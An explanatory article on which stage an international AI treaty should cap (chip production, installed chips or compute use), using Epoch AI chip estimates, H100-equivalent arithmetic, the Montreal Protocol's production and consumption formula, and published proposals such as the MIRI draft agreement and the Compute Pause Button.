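# Which stage an AI treaty should cap: chip production, installed chips or compute use

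## What are the stages between making a chip and using it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design these chips, very few factories make them, and data centres house them by the tens of thousands. An international agreement could limit AI by controlling this hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that governments can detect large groups of chips, keep particular users away from them and count them, and that few firms produce them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because they are easy to copy.

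Negotiators of an AI treaty could limit the chips that factories make in a given period (a production cap), the chips that exist or are installed at a given time (a stock cap), or the computation that the chips perform (a use cap). The stage they choose to limit is the controlled stage. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, involved a similar choice and limits what each country produces and consumes in a year.

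### From wafer to training run

One example is the Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's standard for comparison. Nvidia designs the circuit and sends the files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 300 mm across. It builds transistors and wiring on the wafer in hundreds of steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Technicians then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies, test them and keep the good ones.

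The die does the arithmetic, but it needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM comes in stacks, mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces most of the public figures on the world's AI chips, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. TSMC joins the die and the memory stacks into one unit using CoWoS, its version of a step known as advanced packaging. The finished package goes through a last round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. A production cap could count chips at this point, or count wafers or memory earlier in the chain.

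An assembler mounts the package on a circuit board, a server maker puts several boards into a server, and the servers go into racks in a data centre. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI counts the die, packaging, memory and board as part of "the chip" and excludes network switches, ordinary processors, cooling, power supply and the building.

Our H100 can't do any work until it is installed, which takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to get from delivery to paying use. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Once the chip is running, a developer may use it for a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, or for inference, which means running a finished model for customers.

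AI chips are often owned by one firm and used by another. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. So a cap on production would bind TSMC and its customers, a cap on installed chips would bind whoever owns or houses them, and a cap on compute use would bind the developer who runs the job.

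### Flow, stock and use

Production is a flow, measured in chips per year. The chips installed on a particular day are a stock. The world's stock at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus the chips that came into service, minus those that left it. Use is the number of operations the chips perform over a period, which is zero if they sit idle throughout. An inspector with access to every data centre could in principle count the stock in one visit to each, but measuring production or use requires records that cover the whole period.

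The unit of compute use is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication or addition. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip can perform per second. FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilowatt-hours and kilowatts.

A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C are consistent with the 8-bit speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates the 910C at about 1.5 to 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits and counts 600,000 of these chips as roughly 460,000 H100s, which implies a speed close to 2 × 10^15 for one H100.

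This kind of conversion gives the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion makes a large difference to the totals, as Epoch AI's estimates for four products sold in the second quarter of 2024 show:

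| Chip | Units sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 649,000 | 649,000 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v5e | 375,000 | 74,000 | 0.20 |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 33,000 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI300X | 81,000 | 107,000 | 1.32 |

AMD's 81,000 chips added more computing speed than Google's 375,000. A treaty that counted units would treat Google's TPU v5e and AMD's MI300X alike and give every manufacturer a reason to make each permitted chip as fast as possible. Manufacturers are already moving toward faster chips without a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, the firm that manages their production, rose by about 65% in units while their total computing speed doubled.

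H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of the growth in inference capacity. Still, H100-equivalents are much better than raw chip numbers for a first count of the world's chips.

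### From chips to computation

One identity links the hardware to its use:

**compute used (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)**

The third term is there because chips never run at full speed for long. They wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they stop when something breaks. Suppose an H100 achieves 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chip delivers

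10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

This amount of work is one H100-year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 800 H100-years, so a developer could use 800 chips for a year or 9,600 chips for a month. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. At 20%, the same run would need 1,600 H100-years. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, it would need 400.

Much larger runs have already taken place. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 40,000 H100-years. Developers no longer routinely publish such figures, so there may well be larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. In theory, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

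The identity also shows which factors each cap would leave unrestricted. IAPS cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to using more chips, about 27% to faster chips and about 33% to longer runs. A cap on the number of chips would restrict the first factor. If the cap is measured in H100-equivalents, it would also restrict chip speed. No limit on hardware would directly restrict how long the chips run.

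### How many AI chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock roughly tripled that year. This implies that around 13 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025.

Not all of those chips were running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after they are sold, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. A count of chips sold could therefore exceed a count of chips in operation by 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents on the same day, even if nobody cheated on the treaty.

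The estimates are also rough because most chip companies don't disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI works mostly from company revenues, prices and analysts' reports. Its 90% ranges typically span a factor of about two. It covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service, though Epoch thinks this has little effect because so much of the stock is new.

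Epoch AI also counts about 20 million individual chips shipped by late 2025. This matches the total in H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because the newest chips count for more than one H100 and many older ones for a small fraction of one. The 15 million H100-equivalents reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, come from an earlier edition of the estimates, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimated there that the chips alone drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

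The best available figures for 2026 are growth rates. The computing power that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is slower than the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI gives for 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments alone came to about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Extrapolating the 2.6-fold annual growth in total capacity mentioned above gives a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, but nobody has counted those chips.

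### Why the stage matters

A country can obey a cap on chip production while its stock of chips keeps growing. For example, a country might start with 1 million H100-equivalents installed, make the 400,000 a year that a treaty allows, and retire 100,000 older chips a year. If it neither imports nor exports chips, it will have 1.3 million after one year and 1.6 million after two, an increase of 60%. Something similar would happen worldwide if production stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that even flat spending on chips and data centres could enlarge the stock for years.

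Suppose the same country instead has a stock cap of 1 million chips. In the first year, its leading developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, which uses 25,000 H100-years, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The next year, the developer rents 400,000 of the country's chips and trains a new model on them for six months, which uses 200,000 H100-years, or 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The second training run is eight times as large as the first, even though the country has added no chips.

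The chips for such a run would have to come from other users' work, which occupies plenty of them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers' models, cloud customers and other uses, such as recommending posts and advertisements.

A use cap of 10^26 FLOP on any single training run would forbid both of the runs in this example, but it would do little to limit total computation. A run of that size takes 8,000 H100-years, so a country with 1 million H100-equivalents could legally complete 125 of them every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* similarly says that a single developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. To limit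 the total, a treaty would need to cap all computation over a period, and somebody would have to add up the computation used by each job.

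## How did the ozone treaty choose what to cap?

The chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls damage the ozone layer only once they escape into the air. A cap on emissions would have matched the treaty's aim most closely, but like a cap on total computation, it would have required adding up an enormous number of small amounts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important of these chemicals, leaked from refrigerators and air conditioners, sprayed out of aerosol cans and evaporated from solvents used to clean electronics. In *Contrasting Approaches* (1999), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, describes uses in thousands of products and processes across dozens of industries. But few companies made the chemicals. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers.

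Some governments had already tried to control particular uses. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols, and several other countries did the same. Demand fell for a while, but world production began rising again as companies found new uses for CFCs, according to the Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality*.

At a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, experts from governments and industry compared caps on production, caps on use, product bans, mandatory control technology and taxes. Many of them thought that regulating specific uses would be harder and less efficient than an overall limit, according to the *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the negotiations. A workshop paper in UNEP (1986) concluded that a fee on emissions could be efficient in theory but probably wasn't feasible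 in practice.

Production was a reasonable substitute for emissions because most of what the factories made would eventually leak out. As the European Community's delegate said in April 1987, "What was not produced, could not be emitted". Scientists at the same session pointed out that users don't release a whole year's production in that year. So production figures could stand in for emissions over decades but not in any particular year.

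### Exporters against importers

The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, wanted to cap production alone. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the EC's delegate argued that a limit on supply would push every user toward substitutes, that the market would direct the remaining CFCs to the uses that needed them most, and that governments could enforce the limit easily.

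The EC was also a large exporter. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's control article for the United States, says in an interview for ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, that the EC exported about 40% of its output, while experts at Leesburg had put the share at about a third. Under a cap on production alone, European companies could have met the limit by exporting less, which would have left importing countries with most of the shortage. Some participants at Leesburg expected prices to rise in countries that made no CFCs.

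The United States proposed a limit on "adjusted production", defined as production plus bulk imports, minus bulk exports to other parties, minus the amount destroyed. In a February 1987 letter that UNEP circulated to the delegates (UNEP 1987), it called this figure a surrogate for national emissions. It argued that the formula would allow free trade among the parties, share out supplies more fairly and give some responsibility to countries that used CFCs without making them. Each government would have to report only four numbers a year, most of which it could easily obtain.

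Both sides had commercial interests. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the American company DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, saw international regulation as a way into new and more profitable chemical markets. The British producer ICI didn't have substitutes yet, according to Reinstein. Benedick recalls that the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union, which together made two-thirds of the world's CFCs, opposed strong limits of any kind. So the dispute over the formula was partly about which companies would bear the cost.

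Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner, which was to cap both production and consumption. Neither man could propose this under his instructions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. A Swedish paper at Leesburg had already suggested limiting each country's "net use", and participants there thought "consumption" would be a clearer word. In Washington, Reinstein pushed the compromise through over the objections of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

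The negotiators also had to decide how much each country could make and consume. Canada and the Soviet Union had proposed dividing emission rights by formulas based on population and national income. The United States thought governments would never agree on such a formula. The treaty instead cut each country's 1986 levels by the same percentages, with a delay for developing countries.

### The formula

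Article 1 of the treaty defines production, and Article 3 gives a three-step calculation for converting it into the figures that governments compare with their limits.

**1. Calculating production.** *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines a country's production of each chemical as the amount it made, minus any amount destroyed by technologies the parties have approved and any amount entirely used as feedstock, meaning raw material for making other chemicals. Recycled chemicals don't count as production. The original *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 subtracted only destroyed amounts, and the feedstock deduction came later.

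**2. Weight each chemical.** A chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) is the damage it does per kilogram relative to CFC-11, which has a value of 1. It depends on how long the chemical lasts and how efficiently it destroys ozone. In April 1987 scientists recommended a value of 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent, and a provisional value of 10 for halon-1301, a fire-fighting chemical. The country multiplies each amount by the chemical's ODP and adds up the results for each group of chemicals. It does the same for imports and exports.

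**3. Add imports and subtract exports.** This gives the country's calculated consumption:

**calculated consumption = weighted production + weighted imports − weighted exports**

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113. It destroys 50 tonnes of the CFC-11 and uses 100 tonnes of the CFC-113 as feedstock, which leaves 950 and 400 tonnes. Its weighted production is

950 × 1 + 400 × 0.8 = 1,270 ODP-tonnes.

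If it also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 300 tonnes to other parties, its calculated consumption is 1,270 + 100 − 300 = 1,070 ODP-tonnes.

The weights have much the same purpose as H100-equivalents, since a plain count of tonnes would treat a tonne of halon-1301 and a tonne of CFC-11 as equal. They also give industry some freedom. Five CFCs share one limit, so a country can first give up whichever is easiest to replace. It can't trade CFCs for halons, because halons are a separate group with their own limit.

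Under the treaty, a country "consumes" a tonne of CFC-11 in the year it makes or imports it, even if the chemical then sits in a warehouse. The formula covers only chemicals in bulk, so if a factory fills a refrigerator with CFCs and sells it abroad, the CFCs still count toward the consumption of the country where the factory is. Customs officers therefore don't have to estimate how much CFC each refrigerator contains.

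### Why two caps

An example with two countries shows how the compromise works. The first makes 100 ODP-tonnes a year and exports 40 to the second, which makes none. The exporter's calculated consumption is 100 − 40 = 60, and the importer's is 0 + 40 = 40. These add up to 100, the same as total production. Total consumption and total production are always equal when the parties trade only with each other, because every export is another party's import.

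Now suppose that the treaty cuts everything by half. The table shows how much each country's users could receive.

| Rule | Exporter's users | Importer's users |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 40 |
| Production cap only, if exports stop | 50 | 0 |
| Caps on production and consumption | 30 | 20 |

If the treaty caps only production, at 50 tonnes, the exporter can keep everything it makes. If it does, its own users lose a sixth of their supply, and the importer's users lose all of theirs. If the treaty also caps the exporter's consumption at 30 tonnes, the exporter can't sell the other 20 tonnes at home. It can still export them, and the importer's own cap allows it to buy exactly that amount. The treaty doesn't force the exporter to make or sell those 20 tonnes, but the exporter no longer gains by keeping them.

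With only a consumption cap, the exporter could also have made 130 tonnes, shipped 100 to countries without a binding limit and still reported a consumption of 30. Many countries had no such limit at first, because developing countries with low consumption had a ten-year grace period. A production cap of 50 would stop the exporter from making that much. The treaty lets developed countries exceed their production limits by a margin to supply developing countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives this margin as up to 15% in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). It explains that the margin gave developing countries a supply without encouraging them to build new CFC plants.

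Production caps created a problem for chemical companies. According to Reinstein, companies close some plants and run the others nearly full rather than run any below about 70% of capacity. A country whose only plant closed would have production rights it couldn't use, while a neighbour's efficient plant would have to cut back. The treaty therefore lets parties transfer production rights to each other, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits. The treaty's term for this is "industrial rationalization".

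### Exports to countries outside the treaty

The totals are correct only if the importing country has to count what the exporter subtracts. Countries outside the treaty had no such duty, so exports to them would have gone uncounted. The American letter of February 1987 had proposed subtracting only exports to parties, but the delegates in Geneva that April left the question open.

The final text allowed the deduction for a few years, but from 1 January 1993, under UNEP's *Article 3*, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose that 10 of the exporter's 40 tonnes in the example above go to a non-party. Its calculated consumption is 60 before 1993 and 70 afterwards, even though it produces and trades the same amounts. To get back to 60, it has to stop those exports, find a buyer inside the treaty or cut its own supply.

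The OECD says that the change gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The treaty also banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties. Some governments went further in their own laws. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993*, for example, prohibited bulk exports to most non-parties. Every country eventually joined, so the rule now has little effect. Reinstein says that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, which suggests that the threat worked, although financial help for developing countries also attracted members.

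### Reports and licences

Article 7 of the treaty requires each party to report its data every year. In the July 1987 version, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), the required data were production, imports, exports and amounts destroyed, along with figures or estimates for 1986. The treaty's secretariat can use these numbers to calculate a country's production and consumption and compare them with its limits. Governments can also compare reports. If the exporter above reports shipping 40 tonnes and the importer reports receiving only 30, one of the reports is wrong or 10 tonnes went missing in transit. With dozens of traders, though, a gap between total exports and total imports doesn't show which shipment caused it.

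These checks depend on governments reporting honestly, because the treaty gives no international inspectorate a general right to enter chemical plants. An Implementation Committee of ten parties reviews the reports and discusses cases of non-compliance. The Stimson Center notes that late reports and the verification of data have been problems. UN agencies and the World Bank, which carry out projects in developing countries, can confirm some of the numbers. Some definitions were also unsettled when the parties first met in 1989, and their agenda in UNEP included clarifying what "controlled substances produced", "in bulk" and "destruction" meant.

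National governments turn the treaty's limits into legal limits on companies. In the United States, the EPA gave allowances to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in the baseline years, then reduced the allowances on a schedule set by law. Inspectors could therefore compare a company's production and import records with its allowances, without visiting refrigerator owners.

Smuggling became a problem as the limits tightened, because an illegal import never appeared in the importing country's figures. In September 1997 the parties met in Montreal and adopted *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), along with an amendment that added Article 4B. This article requires each party to license imports and exports of the chemicals, including used and recycled ones. Because a licence covers a particular trader or shipment rather than a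 country's annual total, a customs officer can compare it with the cargo, and the exporting country can ask the importing country whether it approved the purchase. Both governments can also add up their licences at the end of the year and check the total against their annual reports under Article 7.

Licensing adds little when a plant makes the chemicals secretly and sells them at home, as happened with CFC-11 in China in the 2010s. No shipment crosses a border, and no government reports the production.

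### How far production fell, and what the caps left out

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to cut production and consumption of the five main CFCs to half of their 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze halons. The parties soon replaced these targets with phase-outs. Developed countries had to stop making and consuming halons by the end of 1993 and CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010 for both. Worldwide production of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by well over 95%.

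The choice of what to cap can't explain all of this. CFC users turned out to have better alternatives than they had claimed. In October 1986, almost a year before the treaty, DuPont announced that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Electronics companies found cheaper ways to clean microchips than using CFCs. By November 2023, richer countries had also paid $5 billion into a fund that helps developing countries comply. The caps still mattered because DuPont's timeline depended on incentives, and a shrinking legal supply of CFCs gave companies a strong incentive to sell substitutes.

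The formula doesn't limit banks, which are the chemicals already inside equipment and foam. An owner could keep running an old air conditioner after 1995 and refill it with recycled CFCs, which don't count as production. Its chemicals could leak for years without affecting any country's calculated consumption.

The original caps also did not limit emissions directly. If two countries each consume 100 tonnes, and one seals it into insulation while the other sprays it from aerosol cans, both report 100 tonnes. The reported figures also leave out leaks from feedstock, because the formula deducts the whole amount that a factory uses as raw material.

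The parties have since made one exception. A 2016 amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals and don't destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. One of them, HFC-23, forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make certain other refrigerants, so a cap on intentional production would do little about it. UNEP's *Article 3* now requires each party to calculate HFC-23 emissions at every facility that generates it, including equipment leaks and vented gas but not amounts that the operator captures. Governments can do this because the emissions come from a limited number of factories, unlike emissions of the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans.

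## Which stage do published AI proposals control?

Most published proposals for an AI treaty put their main limit on compute use. The ozone negotiators decided against controls on use because CFCs had thousands of different uses. Advanced AI training is much more concentrated, since a single run needs thousands of expensive chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentration makes a limit on training practical to verify.

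*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying limits on AI hardware and lists production caps in only two. One is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The other is the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

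### The limits side by side

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an early draft treaty in 2023. Its main provision is a "global compute cap", which would ban developing any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computation. Miotti and other co-authors later wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) for 20 years. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, the plan includes licences for developers, approval from an authority before training and a register of chip locations. It doesn't include a cap on chip production.

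Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps on compute use in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers could use at most 10^27 FLOP to train a model and could run it at no more than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) focuses on who can buy chips. Its Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that verifiably commit to safe and secure practices could accumulate large numbers of state-of-the-art chips.

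| Proposal | Controlled stage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Use | No AI system above an agreed amount of compute |
| *A Narrow Path* | Use | Licences and advance approval for training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Use | 10^27 FLOP to train a model, 10^20 FLOP/s to run it |
| MIRI draft | Use, with an optional production cap | 10^24 FLOP per training run |
| Pause Button | Use and production | A compute threshold for training, and quotas for chip manufacturers |
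| Secure Chips Agreement | Purchase | Large purchases only for countries that meet security conditions |

Aguirre's limit on the compute used in a training run is 1,000 times MIRI's. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within Aguirre's limit but about 500 times MIRI's.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use compute as a substitute because developers can estimate it in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues also reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because a test can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use broader tests to decide when to change the compute threshold. For example, if a new model matches an older one with half the compute, regulators could lower the threshold.

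### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Their rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
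| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto its decisions.

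A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 H100-years under the assumptions used earlier. Some existing models exceed the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, well inside the range that the draft permits with approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

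### Where the chips would go

Inspectors can't check training runs on chips they don't know about. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a facility declared to the coalition. MIRI defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

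Each country would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would still count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training limits. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak speed, which gives

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

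An undeclared cluster of this size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough chips to fall under the rule. Scher and colleagues expect the rule to be difficult to enforce at this size, because inspectors can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

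These measures don't cap the number of installed chips. A country with 1 million H100-equivalents could install another million, as long as it put them in declared facilities and let inspectors check what they were used for.

Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition could not safely monitor only new chips, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 stayed hidden, and someone could connect them all, those 200,000 could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three and a half hours.

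### Production under the MIRI draft

The draft would let factories continue making AI chips. Monitors would track the main processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips reached a declared facility. If monitors couldn't track a factory's chips, the factory would have to stop making them until tracking was possible.

Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to countries outside the coalition would be refused by default. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require the agreement of both the United States and China.

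Since TSMC makes most AI chips, the arrangement would need Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but still allows nuclear inspections under a trilateral agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for chips.

The draft also contains an optional production cap. Under Article VI, the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should allow replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications" while preventing stockpiles that would shorten breakout time. Koopmanschap and Barten rightly credit the draft with a production cap, but the draft sets no number and doesn't require the council to set one. The council decides by consensus, so either country could block a cap.

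If the council used this power as the article describes, the cap could be severe. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rates suggest, and a tenth of them leave service each year. Replacing those chips would take 5 million a year. Chip companies would have added about 30 million in 2026, so even a cap that allowed some expansion would be far below that.

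*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a plan based on the MIRI draft. The plan's list of key elements includes closely tracking chip production, so that only monitored data centres receive new chips, but it does not include a limit on how many chips factories can make.

### Why MIRI doesn't start with a production ban

Scher and colleagues write that governments could prevent large training runs by making sure nobody has the necessary hardware, or by letting people keep it and monitoring its use. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring because AI chips also run useful services. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join the agreement, since only members could make or own them in large numbers.

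They keep a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would remove the risk that new chips are diverted, but the world would lose any useful work they could have done. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they had shut down or were making only other kinds of chips.

The main argument against this choice is that a country could leave the agreement and quickly start a banned training run on chips it already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed, giving others much longer to intervene. They still don't think the extra time is clearly worth shutting off every AI chip, because they expect monitoring to work.

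That expectation depends on when an agreement begins. The draft is designed for a world in which existing models aren't very dangerous to run, so inspectors mostly have to look for new training. If a model could already cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, the coalition would also have to monitor inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder. A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't restrict the use of such a model, while a cap on chip production would at least slow growth in the number of chips available to run it.

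### Production quotas in the Pause Button paper

Al Ramiah and colleagues share MIRI's aim of stopping large training runs, but production limits are a regular part of their scheme. The rules would cap chip output, and countries or groups of countries would divide the permitted amount among their manufacturers. Auditors would check that each manufacturer kept to its quota.

Suppose a bloc is allowed to make 10 million H100-equivalents a year and allots 7 million of them to one manufacturer and 3 million to another. If the second manufacturer makes 3.5 million, an auditor can identify the violation without knowing who bought the chips or how they were used. The EPA's allowances for CFC producers worked in much the same way.

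To give the auditors reliable production figures, the paper proposes a global registry in which chipmakers and factories record how many high-performance chips they make, the chips' technical specifications and their sales. Other records would track each chip after it left the factory, and cloud companies would have to verify the identities of customers who rent large amounts of compute.

The quotas would work alongside limits built into the chips. One design seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that counts the chip's operations and stops the chip at a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this to take several years of research. A simpler version uses the chip's built-in software to set a FLOP budget, and the owner must get a new licence when the budget runs out. Engineers could probably develop this version within a year, but a well-resourced owner might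 be able to forge licences or tamper with the software.

Developers could also evade a limit on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller jobs. Restricting the connections between chips would make this harder, but the paper cites Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them.

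A production quota has none of these problems, since an auditor counts chips at a factory and doesn't need to know what each one computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises international proposals for depending on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable meters inside chips. This is a stronger objection to use caps than to production quotas. But quotas don't limit existing chips, so Al Ramiah and colleagues need the other controls to produce the immediate pause that their paper's title suggests.

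### The missing consumption formula

No published proposal appears to apply the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula (production plus imports minus exports) to AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for governments restricting their own industries to meet a treaty's terms, since the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act after ratification. They don't discuss using its formula for chips.

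Their main limit, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, is the same for every country, so negotiators don't need such a formula to decide how much compute each one deserves. The ozone negotiators had to divide a total, and they argued over whether exporters or importers would bear the shortage. MIRI's optional cap could lead to the same argument, because the draft refers only to "total annual production" and has no rule for which countries would receive the chips.

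The Pause Button's quotas are closer to the ozone treaty's limits, because each country or bloc would have an amount to divide among its manufacturers. On their own, these quotas would resemble the production cap the European Community wanted and would put importers at the same disadvantage.

### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted a treaty like these. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States and China agreed to roughly that kind of first step in 2026.

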